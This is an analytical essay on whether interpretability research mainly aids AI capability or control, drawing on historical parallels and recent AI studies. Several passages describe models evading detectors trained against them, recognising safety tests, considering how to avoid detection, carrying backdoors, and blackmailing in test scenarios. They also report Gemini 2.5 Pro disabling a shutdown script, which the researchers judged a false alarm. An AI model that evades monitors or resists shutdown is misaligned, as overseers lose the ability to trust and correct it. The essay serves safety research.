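Even a scan used only after training loses some value when developers keep retraining until a model passes. Suppose it misses 10% of flawed models, and each attempt produces another flawed model with an independent chance of slipping through. After seven attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is

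1 − 0.9⁷ = 52%

Using the scan as a reward is much worse, because training then favours whatever passes at every step.

Goodfire suggests using different tools for training and testing. Training needs fast tools, such as sparse autoencoders. Developers could reserve slower ones, such as models that answer questions about another model's activations, for the final audit. McGrath concedes that the tools may share assumptions, for example about superposition, so a model that learned to evade one might evade the others. He says he would first want serious audit exercises to confirm that investigators can still find problems after this kind of training. None of the experiments above reports such an exercise.

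Neel Nanda argues that researchers can't know whether using interpretability in training is safe until they study it. All training rewards some imperfect proxy for what developers want, and he sees no reason in principle to allow this for behaviour but forbid it for activations. Some goals may be easier to specify in terms of a model's internals, such as whether it behaved well for the right reasons or only because it knew someone was watching. Nobody yet knows whether a new probe would work on a model trained against an old one, or whether other interpretability tools would still work. Nanda worries more about refitting the probe every hundred steps or so, because the model is then trained against each new probe until none of them work. He also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as the final test.

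His critics reply that developers who train on behaviour can still examine the reasoning and activations that produced it, while those who train on activations have nothing further back to examine. They also expect companies to adopt any useful method unless somebody has already proved it harmful. Nanda thought the difficulty of changing large training systems would delay adoption, but another participant in the debate estimated that the work would take a few days.

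Nanda's argument justifies experiments on small models, where a ruined detector does no harm and researchers can learn from it, but not using the method on a leading model before those experiments are done. He doesn't claim otherwise. He also guesses that training for pure capability, such as tidier code, would damage audits less than training for safety, because safety training acts on the signals auditors need. If he is right, the least risky use of intentional design is to improve capability.

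### Goodfire's commercial interest

Goodfire has a financial reason to believe the method is safe. By March 2026 it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, and Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that its contracts start at seven figures. Its customers want models that work better for their purposes. Goodfire also sells monitoring, so it would lose business if its training methods made models unreadable. McGrath said the company withholds some results, partly for commercial reasons and partly in case they prove dangerous. Outsiders therefore can't check all of its claims.

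Leading developers are interested too. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the purpose of Goodfire's work as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thinks it looks a lot like contract work. A company that helps debug a training run is less independent when it judges the result. However, this doesn't show that OpenAI rewards models for their activations.

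### Answers to the four questions

1. **Did the explanation come before the working thing?** Gemma worked before anyone studied its hallucinations. The probes came before the improved version, but they only detect false claims, and Prasad and colleagues say that the mechanisms behind the improvement remain elusive.
2. **What did people first use the explanation for?** They used internal signals to reduce invented facts, which makes a model both more useful and more predictable. Nobody has yet shown the faster learning that Goodfire expects.
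3. **Would the gain have come without it?** Gemini could have supplied the rewards directly, at about 90 times the cost. Developers can also remove some unwanted lessons by rewriting the data, if they know what to look for.
4. **What besides knowledge did control require?** It took an outside source of truth, a frozen copy of the model and tests for side effects. It also requires developers to leave at least one good detector out of training, even when using it would improve their results.

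## What the cases share and where AI differs

The table gives short answers to the four questions for all nine cases. The column on what would have happened without the explanation is the least certain, because it depends on judgement.

| Case | Which came first | First use of the explanation | Likely outcome without it | What control needed besides knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engines and boilers | Working engine | Heat theory: efficiency. Boiler research: safety rules | Most early gains in efficiency, and some of the gain in safety | Salaried inspectors who could refuse a licence, a pressure test |
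| Nuclear fission | Explanation | Reactors and bombs | Almost no gain | Absorbers and cautious design for reactors; treaties and a right of entry for weapons |
| Metal fatigue | Mixed | Safer cabins, then inspection intervals | Fail-safe design, but guesswork about when to inspect | Crack detectors, flight records, compulsory rules |
| Drug safety | Working drugs | hERG: screening. Cereblon: cancer drugs | Later and costlier detection; slower drug design | An agency able to refuse a drug, agreed thresholds |
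| Genetic engineering | Explanation | Cutting and splicing DNA | No gene splicing for decades | Scientists willing to pause, a funder with leverage, later criminal law |
| Model design | Working models | More accurate or cheaper models | Many of the same designs, somewhat later | A safety property to measure and a reason to measure it |
| Misuse probes | Working models and probes | None yet; the probes detect misuse without one | Much the same detection | Labelled examples, a policy, a second check |
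| Pre-release audits | Working models | Judging how far to trust a safety test | Some of the same findings | Access to activations, power to delay a release |
| Interpretability in training | Working models | Fewer invented facts | A similar gain at much higher cost | An outside source of truth, a detector kept out of training |

The explanation clearly came before the technology only in fission and genetic engineering. In both cases people used it for capability, and trial and error could hardly have produced the same result. Where the technology came first, people initially used the explanation for capability in some cases and for control in others. Neural networks also came before their explanation, so Hoogland's comparison with the steam engine fits them better than Bushnaq's comparison with the bomb.

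Inventors can also use fragments of an unfinished science, so the order is less clear-cut than in the table. Crawford finds that almost every major innovator in steam engines consulted a physicist or mathematician. Richard Trevithick, for example, asked the mathematician Davies Giddy how much power he would lose by releasing steam into the air instead of condensing it. Giddy answered that he would lose one atmosphere of pressure, which is a fifth of the push on the piston when the steam is at five atmospheres. Trevithick could use this answer without a theory of heat.

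### Which explanations help control

Explaining how something normally works has mostly helped designers, as it did with induction heads, nuclear fission and the bacterial defence against viruses. Delayed neutrons are an exception, since they are a normal part of fission and make a reactor controllable. Curtiss's disabled bacteria are another, because he had to know what their genes normally did in order to disable them. But in both cases the people who wanted control also wanted to use the technology, and control let them use it.

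Explaining a failure helped control in the cases of burst boilers, the Comet's cabin and the blocked hERG channel. In two AI cases, it improved capability instead. Zeiler and Fergus explained a fault in an image network and made it more accurate, and Fu and colleagues worked out which information state space models failed to retain and built H3. Both failures were poor performance, which mainly hurt the builders. Builders have a strong incentive to fix a machine that works badly, but may keep selling one that occasionally kills a passenger. Explaining a failure therefore tends to help control when the failure hurts somebody other than the builder. Thalidomide is an exception, since explaining its harm mostly helped drug designers.

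Control followed most reliably when people had a measurement that was easy to make and somebody had the power to act on it. Drug regulators had both. The steamboat inspectors of 1838 had neither, and the nuclear inspectors in Iraq had only the measurement. Misuse probes show that the measurement does not have to come from an explanation. People can also impose restrictions without a measurement, but they have trouble telling which ones to keep. The Asilomar restrictions came before anyone could estimate the hazard, and later proved largely unnecessary.

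Improving capability takes money and materials as well as a willing builder, and in medicine it also takes a licence. German physicists were willing to build a reactor but lacked pure graphite, and the first PROTAC reached patients 25 years after chemists described the design. But builders seldom need the agreement of people who would lose from the project. Control usually requires either that agreement or a law that overrides objections. Steamboat owners, airlines and drug companies all had to bear costs for other people's safety, and they could object or delay. This difference accounts for more of the nine cases than the kind of explanation does.

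### Two cases from outside the sample

All these patterns come from the nine cases themselves, so two others, both famous for being one-sided, provide a modest check.

The transistor, a small electronic amplifier made from a semiconductor, brought capability with little control. Computer History Museum's *1931* describes how Alan Wilson used quantum mechanics that year to explain the odd electrical behaviour of semiconductors by their impurities. Nelson (1962), in *The Link Between Science and Invention*, traces how Bell Laboratories used this theory after the Second World War. William Shockley's first amplifier produced roughly a thousandth of the effect he had calculated. John Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were the cause, and while he and Walter Brattain were testing such ideas, they stumbled on an amplifier that worked on a different principle. Explaining it drew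 attention to charge carriers that physicists had neglected, and Shockley then designed a better type, the junction transistor, on paper before anyone built one. Julius Lilienfeld had proposed a semiconductor amplifier in the 1920s, before the theory existed, but IEEE-USA InSight notes that a practical version of the type Shockley first tried took more than 15 further years of work on materials. Bell paid about half a million dollars a year for its solid-state research and needed nobody's consent. The failure Bardeen explained had harmed only the people building the device, and explaining it led to capability, as the narrower pattern predicts.

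Understanding ozone chemistry led to control but added little capability. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, release chlorine high in the atmosphere. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂), then gives it up (ClO + O → Cl + O₂) and can destroy more ozone. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before there was proof that CFCs caused the ozone hole. NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* places the main findings of an Antarctic expedition in October 1987, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, dates the proof to March 1988. According to Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks*, the protocol required governments to halve five major substances from 1986 levels by 1999. Governments then extended the list of controlled substances from 8 to more than 90.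 The harm fell on people other than the makers, which fits the pattern, but control was also easier because the makers had substitutes to sell. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont, which made a quarter of the world's CFCs, patented a process for the leading alternative in 1980 and saw a large market for it. The Revelator adds that the industry disputed the science until it could replace CFCs economically.

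### Counting how often science leads invention

Two American agencies tried in the 1960s to measure how much new technology owes to science, and reached opposite conclusions. *Project Hindsight* (1969), by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, examined 20 military systems, including missiles, torpedoes and a transport aircraft. It traced the ideas that had made each system better than its predecessor to the people who first tested them. In 61% of the 710 cases it documented, those researchers were working towards the needs of a specific system. Recent research done purely to extend knowledge contributed very little.

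The National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covered five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (a material used in computer memory) and matrix isolation (a way of trapping unstable molecules for study). About 70% of the events its teams traced were "nonmission" research, done without a particular application in mind. All five innovations originated in such research.

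Much of the disagreement comes from how far back each study looked. Project Hindsight counted only events after the Second World War. It found that basic research aimed at an assigned problem took about nine years to reach a weapon system, while some undirected research took 20 years or more, so its time limit excluded much of the undirected research. TRACES went back as far as the 1850s, and 70% of its nonmission events happened more than 20 years before the innovation.

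The TRACES figures allow a rough estimate of how much a 20-year limit matters. Of every 100 events, 70 were nonmission research, and the limit would leave 21 of those. The other 30 were mission-oriented research or development. If all 30 were mission-oriented research, of which 38% happened more than 20 years before the innovation, about 19 would remain. If all 30 were late development work, all would remain. The nonmission share would therefore fall from 70% to

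21 / (21 + 19) = 53%, or 21 / (21 + 30) = 41%

So the limit accounts for a large part of the disagreement, but it would not bring the share anywhere near Hindsight's.

The choice of technologies also matters, because Hindsight studied mostly improvements to existing kinds of weapon, where engineers could build on established science, while TRACES studied new products. Counting events gives a minor component the same weight as the theory behind the transistor. The Defense Department's team knew this, and Project Hindsight warns that people ignorant of wave mechanics could hardly have invented the transistor. Each sponsor also had a stake in the answer, since the Defense Department wanted a return on its research budget and the National Science Foundation paid for research without a set purpose. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, accuses the foundation of using unscientific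 studies to discredit Hindsight in advance. The foundation's sample of five does look favourable to its case, but Hindsight's time limit is still a flaw.

Patents let modern researchers count far more inventions. In 2017 Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones linked US patents to research papers through their citations. Links can be indirect, as when a patent cites an older patent that cites a paper. *Beyond Patents*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes their main results, that 61% of patents link back to a paper and 80% of cited papers link forward to a patent. The 80% figure leaves out papers that nobody cites. Citations also don't show that an invention depended on a paper, because applicants cite earlier work mainly to mark out what their patent legally covers. An inventor may cite a paper that had no influence, or learn from a colleague and cite nothing.

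All three studies start with successful inventions or weapons, so they mostly miss control. They leave out safeguards such as treaties and an inspector's right to refuse a boiler, which are neither patented nor components of a machine. Some safeguards are patented, such as Curtiss's bacteria and DuPont's substitutes for CFCs, but a citation count would record both as ordinary inventions. The 61% figure therefore measures how often technology draws on science, not how often understanding makes technology safer. A comparable study of control would have to start with known hazards, trace which safeguards reduced them, and include the hazards for which nobody found a safeguard.

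### One company, both uses

The federal steamboat inspectors of 1852 did not work for the steamboat owners. In AI, the same few companies build the strongest models, do much of the research into the models' internals and run the safeguards. A safety team's finding can therefore reach a design team almost at once, but it can reach a safeguard just as fast. For example, Google added probes that detect misuse to Gemini without waiting for a law to require them.

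Concentrating both uses in one company speeds them up, and favours the kinds of control that the company wants for its own reasons. Catching misuse protects its reputation, and reducing hallucinations improves its product. It has less reason to act on a finding that would delay a release. Drug companies also test their own products, but they can't sell a drug until a regulator approves it, whereas California's SB 53 doesn't require AI developers to obtain such approval. When safety conflicts with sales, this arrangement therefore favours capability.

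### Models that last for months

Anthropic released four versions of Mythos between April and November 2026, or about one every ten weeks. Guidelines on testing for hERG came ten years after it was identified. If regulators took that long to write rules for a version of Mythos, Anthropic would release about 50 more versions in the meantime at this pace.

Findings about one model's internals also become outdated sooner because developers replace models quickly. Goodfire lists a related unsolved problem, which is that the meaning of a model's parts drifts during training, so interpretability tools can become outdated. Findings about a general task stay useful longer. For example, successive designs used the short convolution because many models need to recall earlier input, whatever their weights. Labelled examples and test scenarios for control can also be reused with new models, even when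 engineers have to refit the probe.

Overall, this difference tends to make control by law harder. Its effect on control by companies is less clear, because each new version is also a chance to install a better safeguard. An airline may fly an aircraft with a known weakness for decades, while a company that runs its own model can replace it for every user in a day. The company loses that advantage once people have downloaded the weights.

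### Fast progress by trial and error

AI developers can improve models without explaining how they work. They use scaling laws, which are curves fitted to earlier results, to estimate how much a model will gain from more data and computation. Cornish engineers similarly improved steam engines for decades without a sound theory of heat. That precedent makes it look less surprising that AI technology is advancing so much faster than the science, which is why Goodfire calls AI a "surprising anomaly."

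If most gains in capability would arrive anyway, understanding adds less to them, and the balance shifts towards control. Trial and error can improve safeguards too, but it is a poor way to learn about rare or hidden dangers. A developer who changes a model's design gets a score after every test. But if a dangerous behaviour occurs once in 10,000 sessions, the developer has to watch about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it even once, because

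1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 0.95

One example may not reveal the cause, but understanding the mechanism could show where to look. In such cases, it helps control more than design. This advantage could shrink if the easy improvements run out, because designers would then have more use for a theory.

### AI systems that do research

AI systems now write code, run experiments and analyse results for the companies that build them. This could shorten the path from an insight to a product, but it does less to speed up negotiations over a law. Suppose a finding takes 12 months of research, after which a company needs 3 months to put it into a model and a government needs 24 months to turn it into an enforced rule. If AI made only the research ten times as fast, the total time would fall from 15 months to about 4 for the company and from 36 months to about 25 for the government.

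| | Capability | Control by law |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 12 months | 12 months |
| Putting it to use | 3 months | 24 months |
| Total | 15 months | 36 months |
| Total with faster research | 4.2 months | 25.2 months |

Control arrives sooner than before, but still 21 months after capability. That delay used to be 1.4 times as long as the whole process of getting to a better model, and is now five times as long. A government would therefore be more model generations behind, even though the delay in months had not changed.

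Software-based control can keep up better. DeepMind has already automated a search for better probes, and Anthropic has AI investigators examine transcripts. Goodfire predicts that such agents will become strong enough to serve as the final test of a model, and bases much of its optimism about keeping training and testing separate on that prediction. But an automated search needs a score to optimise. Probes can be scored by their accuracy on labelled attacks, but there is no agreed score for whether a model would deceive its developers. Capability has many such scores, so AI-run research probably helps capability more than control for now.

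Some people in AI safety fear a stronger form of this effect, in which AI systems use interpretability to redesign their successors with little human help. McGrath writes that his company, Goodfire, is not trying to bring this about, but others who read its published methods could still try.

### An object that reacts to the test

An AI model may itself defeat an inspection, because it may recognise the test, as Sonnet 4.5 did, or learn to evade the detector. A crack, by contrast, grows at the same rate whether or not anyone inspects it. The nearest historical parallel is Iraq, where officials arranged for the declared sites to pass inspection, but there people did the hiding and the uranium itself remained just as measurable.

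This makes control harder, because it undermines the easy, trustworthy measurement that control often depended on. It hinders capability much less. A developer can run a program that a model has written to see whether it works, and detecting the test won't enable the model to write a program it otherwise couldn't. Good behaviour in a safety test is weaker evidence of what the model will do in real use. Mechanistic understanding can therefore be used in control to check whether the test itself changed the result, a use it never had with boilers or aircraft.

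## Research directions that favour control, and what to publish

Researchers and funders can choose their next project without deciding whether interpretability as a whole helps capability or control. The nine cases suggest four tests for a project.

1. Does it target a specific hazard or general performance? An account of why a model cheats mainly helps people who want it to stop. An account of why it forgets long texts helps anyone who wants a better model.
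2. Does it describe one model or a whole architecture? Designers can reuse a finding about an architecture in every later model of that kind.
3. Does it yield a detector or a design rule? A detector leaves the model's abilities as they were, while a design rule is a recipe for changing the next model.
4. Who can use it first? An auditor with access to the model can try a detector at once, and a designer can do the same with a design rule.

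Research is more likely to favour control if it addresses a specific hazard, applies to a single model, produces a detector, or has an auditor ready to use it. Having an auditor ready probably matters most, because in the historical cases whoever was ready to act used the findings first. Applying to a single model is the weakest sign, because it makes the research less useful for safeguards as well as for capability.

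| Direction | Target | Scope | Product | Likely first user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing models before and after training | Whatever the training added | One pair of models | List of suspicious changes | Auditors |
| Detecting deception | Specific hazard | One model | Detector | Monitoring teams |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | Specific hazard | One model | Edited model | Developers preparing a release |
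| Training-data attribution | Either | One model and its data | Ranked training examples | Training teams |
| Learning dynamics | Mostly general | Many training runs | Forecasts of what models will learn | Training teams |
| Architecture-level circuits | General | Whole architecture | Design rule | Model designers |
| Automated interpretability | Either | Any model | Descriptions of parts | Whoever can pay for the AI agents |
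| Models built to be interpretable | General | New architecture | Design rule for readability | Interpretability researchers |

### Projects that start from a hazard

Developers usually train a model broadly, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning can show what fine-tuning added. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, made this comparison neuron by neuron for models with planted behaviours, including backdoors, which appear only after a secret trigger. They identified the neurons responsible and built auditing methods that find the behaviour from the weights, so an auditor doesn't have to happen to find the trigger.

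Comparing models can also reveal where a skill comes from. Nanda describes a comparison of an ordinary model with a version trained to reason step by step. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The ordinary model could continue such sentences fairly well but was bad at picking when to start them. When the researchers had the ordinary model write the text and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack, they recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. They wanted to test an explanation, but a developer could take the result as a hint about how to get reasoning with fewer resources.

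Detecting deception does well on all four tests, and the need for it is growing. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, writes in a December 2026 post, *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also reports that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. A monitor that reads activations could still work when the text reveals little, as when Anthropic's tools indicated that Mythos Preview was considering how to avoid detection.

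But a detector can pass its tests without recognising deception. Nanda warns that one which catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would score very well on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives strategically. A detector that worked would also help capability indirectly, because companies would give models tasks they now reserve for people they trust.

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model, or "unlearning", is harder than test scores indicate. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget material about cyberattacks. Most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so a model could do no better than guessing on a test of hazardous knowledge while still containing the answers. Interpretability helped control here by showing that a safeguard was weaker than it looked. If removal worked, though, companies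 would have fewer reasons to keep strong models private, and developers could use the same editing methods to correct outdated facts without retraining.

### Projects that study training

Training-data attribution asks which examples taught a model a given behaviour. One family of methods in the survey by Barez and colleagues uses gradients, which show how the model's error changes as each weight changes. A training step on example z moves the weights by −η g_z, where g_z is the gradient for that example and η is the step size. The model's error in predicting some behaviour b then changes by approximately

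−η (g_b · g_z)

If η is 0.1, g_z is (2, 1) and g_b is (3, −1), then g_b · g_z is 5 and the error falls by 0.5, so the example made the behaviour more likely. The TracIn method adds up such terms over snapshots saved during training.

Goodfire used attribution for control in its work on Ai2's Olmo model, tracing some of the model's new compliance with harmful requests to particular training pairs. But the same calculation can rank training examples by how much they improve a model's mathematics, if the behaviour being traced is a correct answer. Training teams routinely choose data for performance, so attribution probably favours capability unless a project begins with a hazard.

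Research on learning dynamics studies how a model changes during training. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 Goodfire essay by Cammarata, describes neurons that grow new branches as they learn. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Knowing what a model will learn next could help a training team order its data and save computation. It could also help with control. If researchers could forecast from early signs that a model would develop a dangerous behaviour, its developer could change the training while that still took little effort.

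### Projects that study the machinery

A circuit is a group of connected parts that carry out a task together, such as the heads that let a model repeat a name. Circuits that recur across an architecture do worst on the four tests, because designers can use them first, as the designers of H3 did. Research on circuits continues to advance. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) credits the research group Transluce with showing in November 2025 that circuits built from single neurons can be both small and faithful to what the model does. An account that holds for all Transformers could also be useful for safeguards, because it could help engineers decide where to attach a monitor in a model that nobody has trained yet.

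Automated interpretability uses AI agents to study how models work. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had agents run experiments on neurons in an open model from Alibaba and describe each neuron in words. Given only the description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The team also switched neurons off and substituted activations simulated from their descriptions, which repaired 73% of the damage that a substitute could have repaired.

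Telling passages that activate a neuron apart from random text is a fairly easy test. If a description wrongly predicted activation in 5% of ordinary passages, and the neuron were strongly active in only one passage in 1,000, there would be about 50 wrong predictions for each correct one. Still, there are few auditors and millions of neurons, so agents remove a real obstacle to control. Companies can also use the agents to look for inefficiencies, and those that build the strongest models can run the most agents.

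Other researchers train models to be readable from the start. Leo Gao of OpenAI defends this work in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In 2022, researchers traced how a small language model works out who received something in a sentence about two people. The circuit they found contained more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao's team trained models with far fewer connections and could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

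The third test is misleading here because the design rule this work yields makes models easier to inspect. Nanda sees no sign that such models will become efficient enough to compete with leading ones. If they did, designers could read a clean circuit as an algorithm and speed it up, which is what Segerie feared would happen if GPT-4 were rewritten as ordinary code.

The eight directions in this list cover five of the six research orientations in the survey by Barez and colleagues: pragmatic, ambitious, developmental, automated, and one that traces the causes of behaviour across time. They leave out the sixth, the introspective orientation, in which models interpret themselves. A model that accurately reported its own aims would be very useful to an auditor, but researchers need independent ways to validate such reports, since a deceptive model could also lie about its aims. Introspective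 research also carries a capability risk, because a system that can analyse its own workings is better placed to improve them.

### Targeted or exploratory work

Targeted research starts with a hazard and stops when it has a remedy, so it should produce fewer findings that help only designers than exploratory research, which is driven by curiosity about how a model works. But exploratory research may reveal a hazard that nobody thought to target.

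In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved to targeted work. Nanda explains that the team now chooses a problem whose solution would make advanced AI safer, then finds a "proxy task", a measurable version of that problem in today's models. Researchers may still explore, but they aim for promising results within about two weeks and drop insights they cannot confirm on an objective task. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them by how well they rebuilt activations, and now thinks this taught it little. When it tried them on a practical task, it expected probes built from their features to handle unfamiliar inputs better, but they mostly did not.

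One of the team's examples needed no interpretability tools. While working through mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they added a line to the prompt saying that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. The investigation showed that the apparent self-preservation was a false alarm, and it didn't teach anyone how to build a stronger model.

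Gao replies that methods like these fail when two explanations predict the same behaviour. He compares using them to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. With a proper debugger, a programmer can watch the whole program run and may find at once that several assumptions were wrong. He also expects future AI to differ greatly from present models, so a remedy that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Gao admits that the field has a long way to go, since every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests.

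A sceptical commenter on Gao's essay argued that nobody can fully understand a model that has absorbed so much detail about the world. The commenter added that if the aim is only to give better-supported answers to particular questions, it is hard to see how the ambitious programme differs from the pragmatic one. This is a stronger objection to the slogan of complete understanding than to the research, most of which the commenter wanted to continue.

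The pragmatic approach can also overlook research that produces understanding. The post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that comparing every method with simple alternatives selects those that perform better, whether or not they produce understanding. A reader of Nanda's essay points out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of mechanics and evolution before they had the theories. This is true of great discoveries, but the same argument can justify almost any project, because nobody can show in advance that it won't lead to one.

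Better evidence comes from two exploratory projects that Nanda describes. Anthropic's work on test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 began when researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The steered model blackmailed people more often in the test scenarios, and the work became part of a safety audit. The comparison of ordinary and reasoning models also began with an open question, and led to a way of recovering reasoning performance. The first team was exploring how a model behaves in safety tests, while the second was exploring how a model gets better answers. Two examples prove little, but they suggest that researchers who want to favour control should explore where models misbehave, even without a particular hazard in mind.

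By December 2026 Anthropic's team had also moved away from its goal of fully explaining how models work. Lindsey writes that it now concentrates on research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including tracing the causes of incidents and monitoring for misaligned behaviour that models don't put into words. It still does some basic research on how models think and generalise. Both companies' teams now work mainly on near-term problems, so a researcher elsewhere who pursues complete understanding is less likely to duplicate their work.

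### What if single neurons are readable?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because most neurons in language models seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Cammarata now argues that the field misread this evidence. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, since they may do different jobs, and calls each a pole. In preliminary checks of one open model, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

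Some of the confusion came from looking only at what makes a neuron respond. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron was active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but the neuron makes "John" more likely in both cases. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

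Tigges and colleagues add that few neurons matter at any one moment. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations among the neurons they studied, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

The findings have met resistance. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that more than 99.99% of what happens inside the best models is still unexplained. A neuron with one clear function may be only a small part of a computation that nobody understands.

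Measurements across models of different sizes support that worry. inneratom-ai allowed the same 2.9% rise in error and counted how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has 36 times as many neurons. The number needed therefore grew by a factor of about

36 × 21.5 / 37.9 ≈ 20

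from 14,000 to 286,000 per token. An auditor might have a good description of each of those neurons and still not understand how they produce an answer together. Nor does anyone outside the leading companies know whether the findings apply to their unpublished designs, as testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out.

If the findings hold, interpretability will take less work, whether it is used for capability or control, because researchers can study a model directly instead of first training a second network to untangle it. Shone and Dunlap used neurons as detectors without any labelled examples. The neurons generally recognised harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. An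 auditor who suspects a new kind of misuse could start looking for it before anyone has collected examples.

The most suggestive result for capability comes from InceptionV1, an old image network. Cammarata reports that almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easily interpretable. After design changes that other researchers had invented to help deep layers learn, 99–100% were easily interpretable, with the same network size and training data. Readable neurons and effective learning went together, so a designer might treat an unreadable layer as a sign of a fault, as Zeiler and Fergus did with their filters. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks about buying Goodfire or forming a partnership, but this doesn't show whether he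 wanted to use it for capability or control.

Cheaper interpretability tools probably help outside auditors more than design teams, because auditors have small budgets and little time with a model before release, while design teams could already afford expensive tools. But auditors benefit only if companies let them examine the model's neurons.

### Measuring spillover

Most claims about spillover rest on judgement, but part of the spillover is easy to measure. Anyone who tests a new safety method can report general benchmark scores alongside the safety score, before and after applying the method, to show how much general ability rises, if at all.

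A second check asks whether the safety measure contains any information that general ability doesn't. The 2024 study *Safetywashing*, led by Richard Ren, combined many models' results on standard tests into one ability score per model. It then checked how closely each safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order, using the rank correlation

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models come in the same order on both lists except that the last two swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with ability, so a company could present ordinary progress as progress in safety. Measures of hazardous knowledge went the other way, with stronger models knowing more that could do harm.

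The same idea applies to a single method. Suppose the safety score of existing models is typically 18 + 0.8 × the ability score, and two research teams each improve the same model.

| | Ability | Safety | Safety expected at that ability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60 | 66 | 66 | 0 |
| First method | 70 | 74 | 74 | 0 |
| Second method | 61 | 74 | 66.8 | +7.2 |

Both methods raise safety by 8 points. The first improves safety no more than any other way of making a model stronger would, but nearly all of the second method's safety gain is separate from ability. The second method raises ability by only one point, which is at most a month of ordinary progress if leading models gain 12 points a year. This measures the spillover in time, as d0themath wanted people to do.

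Some later interpretability experiments included the first check. Goodfire's work on hallucination reported results on ten standard tests, and Tang and colleagues reported general-knowledge scores at every steering strength. Neither covered enough models for the rank correlation, which needs dozens to be reliable.

These checks cover only the model in the experiment, so they can't show whether a designer elsewhere will read the paper and build something better, as happened after the work on induction heads. To measure that, somebody would have to follow a random sample of interpretability papers for several years and record which ones model designers and safety teams used.

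### What to publish

In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, and Lawrence Chan argued that researchers should decide case by case how to publish interpretability findings, weighing how easily each finding advances alignment against how easily it advances capability. They recommended publishing work openly if it has little potential to improve capability, and sharing it first with a small number of trusted people and organisations if it has a lot.

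Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, made a stronger argument that year in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He thought the field wasn't yet close to insights that would greatly improve models. But he expected that if it ever understood models well enough to make a real difference to safety, it would find serious capability gains first, and would need to start working in private before it found them. He proposed a network across organisations whose members would share findings freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capability. He conceded that secrecy slows research and that closing the field early would stunt its growth. He also thought keeping direct capability research private was much more important.

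The main reply is that secrecy holds back a small field. Students can't build on a method that only three companies know, and universities won't hire people whose best work is unpublished. One reader who replied to Soares added that interpretability consists of tools as well as insights, and that tools improve because thousands of people use them, complain and fix small faults. This reader would accept capability arriving six months sooner over five years if everyone could then look inside their own models fairly easily. That is a value judgement rather than a forecast, but it puts a number on the acceptable speed-up, which most contributions to the debate do not.

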